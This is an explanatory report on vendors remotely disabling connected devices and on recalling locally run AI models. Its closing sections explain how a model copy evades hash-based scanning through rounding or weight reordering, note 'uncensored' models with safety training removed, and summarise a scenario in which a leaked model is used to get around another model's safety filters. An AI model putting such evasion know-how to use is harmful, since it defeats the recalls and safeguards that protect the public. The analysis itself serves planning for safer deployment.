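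Some of the answers were unreliable. Two companies promised "lifetime" support on their product pages, but other pages on their websites gave an end date of 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another device, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the length of software support.

The staff didn't open manuals, warranties or other linked documents, so some of the 120 manufacturers may have made a commitment that the survey missed. The survey is better evidence of what a buyer is likely to know, which is what matters for disclosure, because a support period stated only in a manual doesn't help someone choose between two thermostats in a shop.

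FTC staff warned that a company might break existing law by advertising features and then failing to provide the updates those features need, or by leaving support periods out of a written warranty. This was a staff opinion and created no new rule. Two months earlier, consumer groups had asked the agency to act against companies that disable products by ending software support. The groups also objected to companies that later put features behind a subscription or block the transfer of software to second-hand buyers, according to National Law Review's *Consumer Groups Request FTC Action on Software Issues for Connected Devices*.

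The United States also has a voluntary security label for connected products, run by the Federal Communications Commission. The scheme calls for a minimum support date, but Consumer Reports complained in *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices* that companies could ignore that requirement or avoid the scheme. A voluntary label probably attracts the companies that already support their products well. In 2025, Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to make disclosure compulsory and require companies to warn owners before support ends.

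Britain has had such a duty since April 2024. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires manufacturers to publish the minimum period for which a connected product will get security updates, though they can choose how long that is. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will go further from December 2027, requiring manufacturers to state at the time of sale when support will end and to provide at least five years of it, unless the product is expected to be used for less time.

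These laws are mainly about security. A company could publish a five-year support period, fix every security flaw during that time, and still turn off a server the product needs for its main function. Buyers of a hub like Revolv's would also need to know how long the vendor promises to run the service.

Under a separate California law on digital content, in force since January 2025, sellers generally can't use the word "buy" for an e-book or film that they can later withdraw, unless they tell the customer that the purchase is only a licence. Such a rule would have made Amazon's position clearer in 2009, but it wouldn't have prevented Gawronski from losing his notes.

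### Why vendors end services

A connected product costs its vendor money for as long as it works. Consumer Reports' *How to Kill a Smart Device*, which is critical of Spotify, acknowledges that the vendor has to pay for servers, for engineers who fix security flaws, and for updates whenever Android or another outside system changes. Many of these costs stay the same even when few customers remain.

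Suppose two engineers and a server cost $500,000 a year. With 100,000 hubs in use, that is $5 per hub. With only 2,000 left, it is $250 per hub, close to the $299 price of a new one. Refunding all the remaining owners in full would cost $598,000, about as much as running the service for another 14 months. At some point almost any vendor will save money by refunding its customers and ending the service, and the customers may prefer a refund to a service nobody maintains.

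The argument doesn't apply to every product. Android Central's *Spotify killing Car Thing shows why you shouldn't buy hardware* (2024) argued that Car Thing put no extra load on Spotify's servers because it worked through the owner's phone. Spotify would still have had to keep the software secure and compatible with new phones, but it never published what that would cost. Vendors also decide how much a product will depend on servers when they design it, so they are partly responsible for the expense.

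Security is a stronger reason to withdraw a product. The FTC warned in 2016 that a device without updates can expose other systems connected to it, and a hub that opens door locks is an obvious target. Nest cited security as an advantage of its replacement platform. An owner might reply that the vendor should instead disconnect the hub from the internet and let it keep controlling lamps inside the house. That would remove much of the danger, though an attacker on the home network could still reach the hub.

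Releasing the software also carries risks. The code may contain parts that the vendor licensed from other companies and can't publish, and attackers can study it for flaws. Above all, the vendor shouldn't release its signing key. Instead, it can send one last update that lets owners unlock their own devices.

### How to withdraw a product fairly

To withdraw a product fairly, a manufacturer has to prepare before selling it. Consumer Reports recommends that manufacturers set a minimum support period during design, print it prominently on the package, and reserve enough money to pay for servers and a small engineering team for that period, or for at least a year if they haven't promised a support period. The money should go into an escrow account held by a third party. Reserving money would have mattered most for Moxie, because Embodied had none left when it closed.

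Consumer Reports prefers putting money in escrow to putting source code there, since the average owner won't download code and keep a product running. OpenMoxie is a partial counterexample, because a few former employees wrote a server for everyone, though parents still had to install it without any support. Escrowed code may keep a product working long after escrowed money would run out, but only for a few of its owners instead of all of them.

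When a vendor decides to end a service, it should tell owners directly and give them time to find a replacement. Consumer Reports suggests 30 to 180 days for a product that has already outlived its promised support period. Thirty days may be enough for a music player, but a hub that controls locks and heating needs longer, particularly in a holiday home the owner visits twice a year. The announcement should state which functions will stop and which will remain.

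The refund should come with the announcement and cover people who bought the product from a shop. Nest paid back the full price of a hub it had stopped selling more than a year earlier. When Amazon ended its Halo fitness tracker in 2023, it refunded purchases from the previous 12 months and offered to recycle the devices. A fair refund is easier to calculate when the vendor has published a support period. A vendor that promised five years and stopped after two might refund 60 percent of the price, or $180 on a $300 product.

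The vendor should also let owners download their data in a format other programs can read, and keep the data for a while after the service ends, so that people who notice only when the device stops working can still retrieve it. Humane deleted all its customers' data as soon as it turned off its servers. It had good reason not to keep personal data indefinitely, but keeping it for a few more weeks would have helped them at little risk. For books and similar content, the export should include the reader's notes, with enough of the surrounding text to make sense of them.

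Ideally, the product keeps doing its main job after support ends. In 2024, Ecobee stopped supporting a thermostat it had launched in 2008, but the thermostat still controlled the heating. This is easiest if the manufacturer builds in physical buttons and local control from the start. If a device needs a server, the vendor should finish a local version, send out an update that enables it well before the shutdown, and check how many devices have installed it. The vendor should also keep the update available after the main service ends. Hosting one file costs far less than running the full service, and it would let a family that finds its robot in a cupboard a year later start it up again.

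## Mistaken, coercive and malicious disablement

Nest and Humane ended their services by turning off their own servers, and they knew which devices would stop working. Other companies have disabled products by mistake, or over a dispute that did not involve the owners. Attackers have also used a company's own controls to disable its customers' equipment.

### Disabling the wrong devices

The Scottish company FTDI makes a chip that connects simple electronics, such as hobby circuit boards, to a computer's USB port. Counterfeits are common, and some carry FTDI's logo and part numbers. The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014) reported that people on hardware forums had noticed that the company's latest Windows driver (the software a computer needs to use the chip) was disabling the counterfeits.

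Every USB device stores a product number, which the computer reads to choose a driver. FTDI's driver changed this number to zero on counterfeit chips, so computers no longer recognised them. The electronics retailer SparkFun explained in *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips* that the number is kept in the chip's permanent memory, so the chip stayed disabled even on a computer that had never installed the driver. An owner might restore the number, but any Windows computer with the new driver would set it to zero again. Windows could download the driver automatically when someone plugged in a chip, and the owner got no warning.

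A programmer called marcan found that the driver's code left genuine chips unchanged, but on counterfeits it wrote the zero together with a second value that made the chip's memory pass its own error check (Hackaday, 2014). This is strong evidence that FTDI disabled the counterfeits on purpose.

Many owners did not know they had a counterfeit. Manufacturers sometimes quietly substitute cheaper parts. Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* noted that the driver affected even developers who thought they had bought genuine chips. SparkFun was confident about the products it assembled itself but had to test the ones it bought ready-made. Someone who buys a 3D printer has no practical way to run such a test, and by the time the printer stops working, the counterfeiter already has the money. Hackaday readers also pointed out that the driver couldn't tell a chip with a forged logo from a compatible chip sold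 honestly under another name.

FTDI withdrew two versions of the driver within days. Going back to an older version protected chips the driver hadn't yet altered but didn't repair the others. Nobody published a count of the disabled chips.

FTDI had a reasonable case for refusing to support counterfeits, since it pays to develop the driver and owes nothing to people who copy its products. But it could have refused without altering other people's hardware, and its chief executive promised that the next driver would work that way. Hackaday (2016) reported that a new FTDI driver instead inserted the words "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" into the data from a counterfeit chip. This left the chip intact, but a program that expects a measurement and receives text may behave unpredictably, which in an industrial machine could be worse than receiving no data.

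In August 2007, Microsoft's servers mistakenly rejected genuine copies of Windows. Windows contacted these servers to check that each copy was legitimate. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, somebody accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. The valid copies were rejected because the servers lacked a recent change to the way they decrypted product keys.

The rejected computers lost some visual effects, optional updates and a feature that sped up the machine. Windows Defender, the built-in malware scanner, still found every threat but removed only the severe ones. A message on the desktop read "This copy of Windows is not genuine". A software developer in Germany commented under Microsoft's post that they had accused their son and their daughter's friend of stealing the licence key after seeing the failure.

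Microsoft undid the change in less than half an hour. That fixed activation, the step in which a new copy registers itself. The staff assumed it had also fixed the checks on existing copies, but it hadn't, and they had no monitoring that would have revealed the failure. Microsoft's *Update on Validation Issues* says the problem began at 3:30 on Friday afternoon, was fixed at 11:15 the next morning, and affected fewer than 12,000 computers. After Microsoft repaired the servers, each owner still had to visit a website and run the check again to restore their computer. Meanwhile, Microsoft wrongly told some customers that the problem might last until Tuesday.

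The check was fail-open, so computers would have passed if the servers had been down, but the servers were running and returning wrong results. Another commenter asked why Microsoft hadn't disconnected them during the repair. That would probably have been the quickest fix, but only once somebody knew that the checks were still failing.

### Deye's solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind household appliances use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and showed an error message telling owners whom to contact. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* traced the shutdown to a dispute over sales rights. Deye makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other dealers had been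 selling Deye-branded inverters there.

Deye denied controlling the devices remotely. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that each inverter automatically runs regular checks on whether it is authorised and displays a warning if a check fails. It called the check a safety measure, because the inverters lacked the certification that its contracts require for sale in the United States. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions.

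An automatic check can still be remote disablement, and it works much like a lease if the vendor decides which devices pass. Inverters without an internet connection reportedly kept running, which suggests that the check depended on Deye's servers. The safety explanation is possible, but the message listed the United States, Britain and Pakistan with a contact for each, which looks more like an attempt to enforce sales territories.

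The number of affected inverters is unknown. Deye told heise online that there were only "a few", all in the United States, but BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. Someone with a house in Costa Rica commented on BornCity that their inverter, a European model, had also stopped, leaving them without power or running water for 16 days until Deye sent an unlock code. Nobody has verified that account, but a sales restriction could cut off a household thousands of miles from the dispute in this way. Sol-Ark offered affected owners a discount on a replacement, so some of them recovered by buying a second inverter.

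In an article reprinted in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025), Reuters cited three unnamed people who said that the inverters "were disabled from China" and that officials were worried. Experts told Reuters that controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply. DW quotes a higher estimate of about 10 gigawatts, which is less than five percent of the European solar capacity that uses Chinese hardware. According to DW, there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

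Governments have acted on the possibility anyway. Lithuania passed a law in November 2024 that blocks remote Chinese access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. In July 2026, the US communications regulator added foreign-produced inverters to a list of equipment that can't receive new authorisations, partly because foreign firms might turn them off (FCC, 2026). It narrowed the entry in August. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), manufacturers may still send software updates to inverters the agency had already authorised. A vendor could therefore still disable those inverters through an update, but blocking updates would also stop security fixes.

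### Tractors taken from Ukraine

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by CNN's Fylyppov and Lister, puts the loss at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The troops moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and people tracked the journey using the machines' satellite positioning equipment. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

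Much of this account comes from one unnamed person in Melitopol. DW reported that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad said publicly that the stolen machines had been locked, which gives the account some support. The Drive noted that the reports didn't identify who sent the command.

The lock made the machines less useful to the thieves but did not return them to the dealer. CNN's contact said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the harvesters for parts. The thieves may have bypassed it, since DW notes that some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to avoid restrictions on repairs.

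Few people would object to locking thieves in Chechnya out of stolen tractors, but the same command would work on a tractor whose owner had paid for it. A government at war, or one imposing sanctions, could demand that a manufacturer use it against farmers in another country. A farmer whose tractor stopped at harvest time could lose a year's income.

### What the Norwegian bus tests showed

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, investigated this risk before anything had gone wrong. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the company took two buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

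The Yutong bus could receive software over the air, but the VDL bus couldn't. ScandAsia reported that Yutong had access to its bus's battery and power systems for maintenance. Ruter concluded that this access could, in theory, let Yutong stop the bus. It also found that the cameras weren't connected to the internet, so they couldn't send out pictures.

The tests therefore established that a connection to important systems existed, but Ruter didn't report that anyone had used it to stop a bus, during the tests or in service. Fortune (2025) went further than Ruter when it reported that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". People fear that a government could order a coordinated shutdown of a city's buses, and China suspects that chips designed by the American company Nvidia contain an off switch, but both remain fears.

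Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics, but not the systems that drive the vehicle. That may be true of the updates sent so far, but a future update could do more unless the hardware separates the connected parts of the bus from the battery and power systems, which a promise from the manufacturer can't establish.

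Ruter found that it could cut the connection simply by removing the bus's SIM card, which, according to MojaNorwegia, gives the operator full local control. But the bus then gets no remote updates or diagnostics, including any urgent warning about a dangerous battery.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They had entered through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems. They then sent management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect, but did not harm the satellite.

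In its first public account, Viasat said that several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe were affected. It later estimated that 40,000 to 45,000 modems had gone offline. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because they could run without the link, but technicians couldn't monitor or reset them remotely.

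In May, the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so they were the likely target, yet most of the disabled modems were in other countries. The attackers either couldn't separate Ukrainian modems from the rest or chose not to.

The modems had no physical damage, and a factory reset could restore them. But Viasat couldn't repair them remotely because they had lost their connection, and replacing them was often quicker than resetting them. By the end of March, Viasat had sent distributors nearly 30,000 new modems.

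### Safeguards and the delay they cause

A staged release sends a command to a few devices first and pauses before sending it to more. It would have limited Microsoft's error in 2007 and CrowdStrike's in 2024, if somebody was watching the first group for failures. Suppose a vendor has to disable 100,000 phones that can overheat. It sends the command to 1,000 of them, waits four hours, sends it to another 9,000, and waits 20 more hours before sending it to the rest. If the command is faulty and the fault appears within four hours, it harms 1,000 owners. If the command is sound, the last 90,000 phones remain dangerous for an extra day. At the highest rate implied by the Galaxy Note 7 recall notices, they would produce about 0.3 reports of overheating in that time. The delay is justified when the phones rarely overheat, but not when attackers are taking over thousands of devices an hour.

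Requiring several people to approve a command protects against one person's mistake and one stolen password. A second approver might have kept the unfinished code off Microsoft's servers. It might also have stopped the Viasat attackers if the modems had required two valid signatures for destructive commands. The delay in getting approval depends on how many people are allowed to sign. If each approver is reachable within an hour 80 percent of the time, two named people are both reachable within an hour only 64 percent of the time. If any two out of five can sign, enough of them are reachable over 99 percent of the time, assuming that the same holiday or power cut doesn't keep several of them away.

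Requiring two approvers inside the company wouldn't have helped the owners of counterfeit FTDI chips, because FTDI meant to disable the chips. One signature has to come from outside the company. A bus operator, for example, could hold a key that the vehicle checks before it installs anything, which would let Ruter test Yutong's promise about approval. But the outsider could also block a good command, as Verizon did for six days with the Note 7.

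Separate keys limit what an attacker or a careless employee can do with any one of them. The key for routine maintenance shouldn't be able to disable a device, and each region should have its own keys. Dividing the keys this way might have kept the attack on Viasat from spreading so far beyond Ukraine. But in an emergency that affects every region, staff would have to fetch and use each region's key in turn, which could add hours. Losing a key could also leave the vendor unable to reach any device in that region, unless it keeps a protected spare.

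A vendor should also test how to undo a command before sending it. FTDI's change persisted in the chip, Microsoft's customers had to validate their computers again, and Viasat had to ship new hardware. The test should use ordinary devices with no network connection, since a disabled device may be unable to connect. The vendor could let owners restore a device by typing in a code, unique to that device, that they get by telephone. Testing standard commands in advance would leave little delay in an emergency, although an unfamiliar command may need a day or more of work. The codes also need protection, because thieves like those who took the Ukrainian tractors could use them to restore stolen devices.

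Independent logs would have settled several of these disputes. If a third party had recorded the time of each change to Deye's authorisation list and the number of inverters affected, Deye and Sol-Ark couldn't have given the public such incomplete accounts. A log can't stop a bad command, but a company may hesitate to send one that it will have to explain. Copying records automatically takes almost no time, but the vendor shouldn't make devices wait for confirmation from the log, because a log failure would then block urgent commands.

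Exemptions for safety-critical use are harder to arrange, because the vendor often doesn't know where its product is. FTDI couldn't have listed the medical devices that contained counterfeit chips. Owners can register devices that run water pumps or medical equipment, but some won't, and others will register falsely to keep their devices from being disabled. A local override is more reliable, and might let the household in Costa Rica run its inverter for another three days while the owners contact the manufacturer. For a vehicle, the command should take effect only after the driver has parked. Both measures leave the hazard in place for longer, so a vendor dealing with a fire risk might let the bus finish its trip but not give the owner of a faulty battery three more days.

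## Disabling a local AI model through the software that runs it

A file of model weights doesn't connect to a network by itself, so a vendor that wants to disable a model on someone's laptop has to act through the runtime or the system underneath it. The user may have no connection to remove, unlike a bus operator, who can cut off the manufacturer by removing a SIM card.

The vendor's power therefore depends on who supplies that software. The maker of a browser or operating system may provide both the runtime and the model, and update them together. An application's developer may ship a model in encrypted form and control the key. A user who has downloaded the weights and an independent runtime can keep using them without anyone's help.

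### Models that come with the browser or operating system

Google's Chrome browser can run Gemini Nano, a small language model, on the user's computer. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome usually downloads the model when a website or other program first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Chrome tests the graphics processor and picks a larger or smaller version to suit it. It then checks for a new version whenever the browser starts, downloads it in the background and switches to it without a pause. Thomas Steiner, replying to Ellis (2025) in Chrome's developer group, wrote that users won't know when an update has happened.

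Chrome also deletes the model when the disk is nearly full, when an employer's policy forbids the model, or when the user hasn't met certain conditions for 30 days, which may include using the AI functions. This can happen during a session, even while the model is answering. The 30-day rule resembles a lease, except that the user's activity can renew it without any decision by Google.

Google presents these rules as routine maintenance and doesn't describe a command for withdrawing a dangerous model. But it supplies both the browser and the model, so it could presumably send out a safer model, or a version of Chrome that won't load the old one. Replacing the model would usually be better than deleting it, because Gemini Nano powers Chrome's scam detection, according to a Google statement quoted by 9to5Google (2026), and deleting it would remove that protection. In February 2026, Google began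 rolling out a setting that lets users delete the model and stop further downloads.

On Android phones, a system service called AICore manages Gemini Nano. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the phone keeps the old model for up to three days after an update so that it can switch back immediately if the new one fails. This is useful for routine updates, but in a recall the phone could return to the model Google wanted to withdraw. To prevent this, Google would need a way to mark the update as irreversible.

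Apple ties its on-device model to the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists model changes that came with system versions 26.4 and 27. Apple removes older models as new ones download. An owner who puts off the system update therefore keeps the old model. Chrome updates its model separately, so its changes probably reach people sooner because they don't require a new operating system.

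Apple can also withhold the features without replacing anything. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, doesn't currently work on devices bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, it stops working if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there. A similar check could turn off a dangerous model for everyone, but if the weights stayed on the device, anyone who got around the check could use them again. An owner who turns off Apple Intelligence removes the models from storage, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*.

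Soon after the iPhone 17 went on sale, a fault disabled Apple Intelligence on some of the phones. heise online's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone 17* reported that the features worked for a few days and then switched off. The phones prompted owners to download the model again, but the download stalled. Apple apparently fixed the problem on its servers, without a software update, but the fix took several days. A vendor that deliberately deletes a faulty model before its replacement is ready to download may cause the same kind of outage.

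Microsoft distributes Phi Silica, a language model for Windows computers with a special AI processor, through Windows Update. Microsoft's *KB5090934* (2026) describes an April release that installs automatically and replaces the previous version. Microsoft also says that other companies' developers need its authorisation or a token before their programs can use Phi Silica. It could therefore refuse new programs access while Windows itself kept using the model.

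Owners have less control over Phi Silica than over Chrome's model. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* found in August 2026 that owners could remove the image generator but not Phi Silica, though a settings page let them block individual programs from using local models. Brink's *Uninstall AI Components on Windows 11 PC* describes an uninstall button for Phi Silica in test versions of Windows.

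An employer's administrator may be able to disable a local model faster than the vendor can. Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* describes an Edge browser policy that deletes the local model and blocks further downloads, without a browser restart. An administrator who reads that the model is dangerous could set the policy the same day, while home users would have to wait for an update or find the setting themselves.

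| Model | How a new version arrives | Who can remove the model | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Chrome checks at each start | Google, the user or an employer | It keeps working |
| Gemini Nano on Android | AICore updates it | Google, through AICore | It keeps working |
| Apple's on-device model | The owner updates the operating system | Apple, when the system updates, or the owner by turning off Apple Intelligence | It keeps working |
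| Phi Silica | Windows Update installs it | Microsoft | It keeps working |
| Encrypted model in an app | The developer updates the app or the model | The developer, or the user by deleting the app | It works if the phone has stored the key |
| Downloaded file in an independent runtime | The user chooses to download it | The user | It keeps working |

Offline use is one of the main attractions of these models, and Google advertises that Gemini Nano works in airplane mode. They therefore fail open, meaning they keep working without a connection, and a recall can't reach a laptop that stays offline. Most people eventually connect, so the vendor can expect the number of old copies to fall over days and weeks without sending anything new.

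#### What happens to programs built on the model

Replacing a model can also disable what other people have built on it. Some developers had adjusted Apple's model for particular tasks by training adapters, which are small files of extra weights. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one of them explained that each adapter fits only one version of the model, so developers have to retrain it whenever Apple changes the model. The reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27.

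When a vendor recalls a model, adapters made for it also stop working, because an adapter is useless without its model. This makes the recall unusually thorough, but it is a nuisance for developers whose adapters were harmless. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do anything similar, because people who train the model further usually keep a full copy of the original or merge their changes into it.

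An owner can also put a model out of the vendor's reach by copying it. Chrome stores Gemini Nano as a file on the user's disk, and someone who copies the file before an update still has the copy afterwards. The copy is useful only if another program can read its format. Few people would bother to copy a small model when better ones are free to download, but any one of them could put the file online.

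### Models locked inside an application

A developer who puts a model in an app may encrypt the weights, usually to keep competitors from copying them. Katti and Durant (2020) demonstrated Apple's method in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. Apple's server creates a key and keeps a copy, and the developer uses the key to encrypt the model. The weights stay encrypted in the phone's storage. When the app first loads the model, the phone fetches the key from Apple and decrypts the weights only in working memory.

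The phone then stores the key securely, so the app can load the model again without a network connection. Deleting the key would therefore be a poor way for Apple to disable the model, because anyone who had already used it on their phone could carry on indefinitely. Only new users would get an error, since an answer in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* confirms that the model doesn't load if the phone can't fetch the key.

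The system should behave that way, but in July 2025 developers reported failures. In *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, another thread on Apple's forum, one developer wrote that models in a released app had been working and then suddenly failed, with a message that Apple's server had no record of the key. A second developer wrote that all users of their team's released app had the same error. The error was gone the next day, and they suspected an outage at Apple.

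If every phone had stored its key, only new users should have noticed the fault. The developers may have overestimated how many users it affected, or phones may fetch the key again in situations that Katti and Durant didn't mention. A company should therefore test phones that have already used the model before relying on a missing key to disable it or a stored key to keep it running.

The developer can also reach existing copies by releasing an app update that removes or replaces the model. Katti and Durant introduced a service that delivered new models without an app update, though each device controlled when it downloaded them and the app used the new model only at its next launch. To stop offline copies as well, the developer has to build in a lease, for example by making the stored key expire after 30 days. The country doctor with the poor connection would then lose the model whenever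 the connection failed for too long, which would remove one of the reasons for running it locally.

Encryption also has a weak point, because the phone must decrypt the weights to use them. Somebody with full control of the operating system may then be able to copy them from memory. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a stronger method, which sends the keys to a protected program on the phone so that other apps can't read the weights. But Samsung warns that an app with permission to use the model can still attack it from outside. An attacker who asks the model enough questions can train an imitation on its answers. The developer's lease wouldn't affect a copy or an imitation, because neither needs the original key.

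### Files that users run themselves

llama.cpp is a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. A user downloads a file of weights from a public site, gives it to the program and starts asking questions. The program needs no account, licence or connection to do this.

Every step in sending a disabling command is difficult with a local model. The model's developer doesn't know who has a copy, and download counts don't help much, because one person may download a file five times and another may copy it to fifty computers. The model's developer also has no connection to those computers, and llama.cpp's developers have no reason to make it check for a signed command. An owner who agreed to delete the file could still restore it from a backup, and the model's developer would receive no confirmation of whether the file had been deleted.

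The people who maintain the runtime have slightly more influence. They could release a version that blocks a particular model. But users can keep the version they have, and because the source code is public, a programmer can delete the check and share the modified code. Some easier-to-use programs built on such runtimes update themselves, and a block in one of those would probably stop many casual users, though the rest could switch to another program in a few minutes.

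Windows and macOS already scan for malicious software, and Microsoft or Apple could treat a dangerous model as malware and block it. This is the most promising way to reach downloaded copies, because the scanners are already in place on a very large number of computers. It would fail on computers that run Linux or stay offline, and on those whose owners turn the scanner off. Owners would have more reason to turn it off than they do with ordinary malware, because they chose to download the model and want to keep it.

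The scanner would also need a reliable way to recognise the model.

### Why a list of banned files isn't enough

The simplest way to recognise a file is to compute its hash and compare it with a list of known hashes. This works well for exact copies and almost never flags the wrong file.

But people rarely run a model in the exact form its developer published. A model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 14 gigabytes. Someone with a small laptop can round each weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about 3.5 gigabytes and makes the answers only a little worse. The rounded file has a different hash. Converting the weights to another runtime's format or editing the model's name inside the file also changes the hash.

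Further training also produces new files, some of them more dangerous than the original. The Centre for Future Generations notes that thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, with the safety training deliberately removed, are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Each would need its own entry on the list, which nobody could add until they had found the file.

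A better scanner could compare the weights themselves. This would catch many versions that a hash misses, because rounding and light training change each number only slightly. But an owner can disguise a copy by reordering its weights. In a typical layer, swapping two units along with all their connections moves the numbers around without changing the model's answers. A more careful comparison can allow for reordering, though it takes more work, and the owner can respond with heavier changes.

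Matching models by resemblance also creates false alarms. If the original model gives dangerous advice about doses, a hospital may already have trained a corrected version from it. The two would look alike to the scanner, and blocking both would deprive the hospital of the model it had fixed. Someone would have to test the models derived from the original or keep a list of exceptions.

Lists of hashes are more useful on sites that host models than on people's computers. A site controls its own scanner, so it can check every upload and quickly block an exact copy of a file it has removed, but it can't inspect a file that two people exchange on a memory stick.

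### What removal from a download site achieves

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub to take down copies and download tools, but BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

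llama.cpp appeared about a week after the leak, and its first purpose was to run LLaMA on a MacBook. It converted the weights to its own format and rounded them, so even a perfect list of the leaked files would soon have been out of date. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

LLaMA was a hard case because Meta had never meant to publish the weights, and the people sharing them knew it. When a developer withdraws a model it published on purpose, the licence may allow users to keep sharing it. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled the public code page for VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech, after finding that people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended. The licence let anyone copy and share VibeVoice, so users lawfully put copies back online.

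Removal may still deter people who would have tried the model out of curiosity, and it makes it harder for new users to tell a genuine copy from an altered one. It can also break programs that depend on the model. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model by name then failed until someone pointed them to another copy. The deletion in effect disabled those programs remotely, although Runway had sent them nothing. People with a saved copy noticed no change.

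A site that removes a dangerous model should therefore keep the model's page and replace the download with an explanation. Otherwise existing users, who most need the warning, will find only an error message.

### A fleet of one million copies

Suppose a million copies of a model are in use. Vendors manage 70 percent of them through a browser, an operating system or an app, and people run the other 30 percent independently. The vendors send out an update that stops 95 percent of the copies they manage.

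copies still working = 700,000 × (1 − 0.95) + 300,000 = 335,000

The vendors have stopped 665,000 copies, a very good result by the standards of product recalls. But 335,000 copies, about a third of the total, are still running, and nearly 90 percent of those were never within the vendors' reach. Raising the vendors' success rate from 95 to 99 percent would reduce the number still running only to 307,000. Persuading one in five independent users to delete their copies would reduce it further, to 275,000.

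The figures are invented, and few real models have such an even mix. Microsoft manages nearly all copies of Phi Silica, so it could probably stop most of them. Nearly all local copies of a typical open-weight model are independent, so its developer could stop hardly any. The example fits an open-weight model that a phone maker or app developer has also built into its products. If such a vendor truthfully announces that it has disabled 95 percent of its own copies, readers may wrongly conclude that the model is almost gone.

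The number of unreturned Galaxy Note 7s could only fall, as the phones broke or their owners gave up on them, but anyone with one of the 335,000 remaining copies of the model can make another in a few minutes. If the number of copies grew by 10 percent a month, there would be more than a million again within a year. If removing the model from the main download sites cut that growth to 2 percent a month, there would be about 425,000 after a year. Taking down the downloads can therefore matter a good deal, even though it doesn't disable existing copies.

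The number of independent copies may also shrink by itself, because people abandon old models when better ones appear. A free, safer model of similar ability would give them a reason to switch. Offering one may be the easiest way to reduce the number, though it won't persuade anyone who wants the old model because it is dangerous.

How much the remaining copies matter depends on the hazard. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people using it, so stopping two thirds of the copies prevents about two thirds of the harm. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, a single copy may be enough for an attack, and a person planning one is unlikely to accept an update that disables the model.

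### Planning for copies that nobody can recall

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what the developer of an advanced model can do when it discovers a danger after release. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. All these measures depend on controlling access to the model. The paper explicitly excludes open-source models, for which it calls such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

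Their first recommendation is therefore that developers keep control of access, even when a partner company holds a copy of the weights. In that case, the contract should oblige the partner to carry out the developer's decisions. For example, if a phone maker builds another company's model into its products, the model's developer would want the right to demand an update, and both companies should agree on how quickly it must go out.

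In one of their invented scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the safety filters of another company's hosted model, which then gives out instructions for making a dangerous virus. That company has to shut down its own model, a useful product, because nobody can withdraw the leaked one, and the scenario includes no attempt to do so. The company later gets a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better defences.

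O'Brien and colleagues see one way to reach open-source models. Most large-scale use of AI takes place in data centres that belong to cloud companies, and those companies could detect a harmful use, identify the customer behind it and shut it down. This narrows the gap in control, because someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once usually has to rent the computers. Cloud companies can't do this for a model that runs on a laptop or in an organisation's own data centre.

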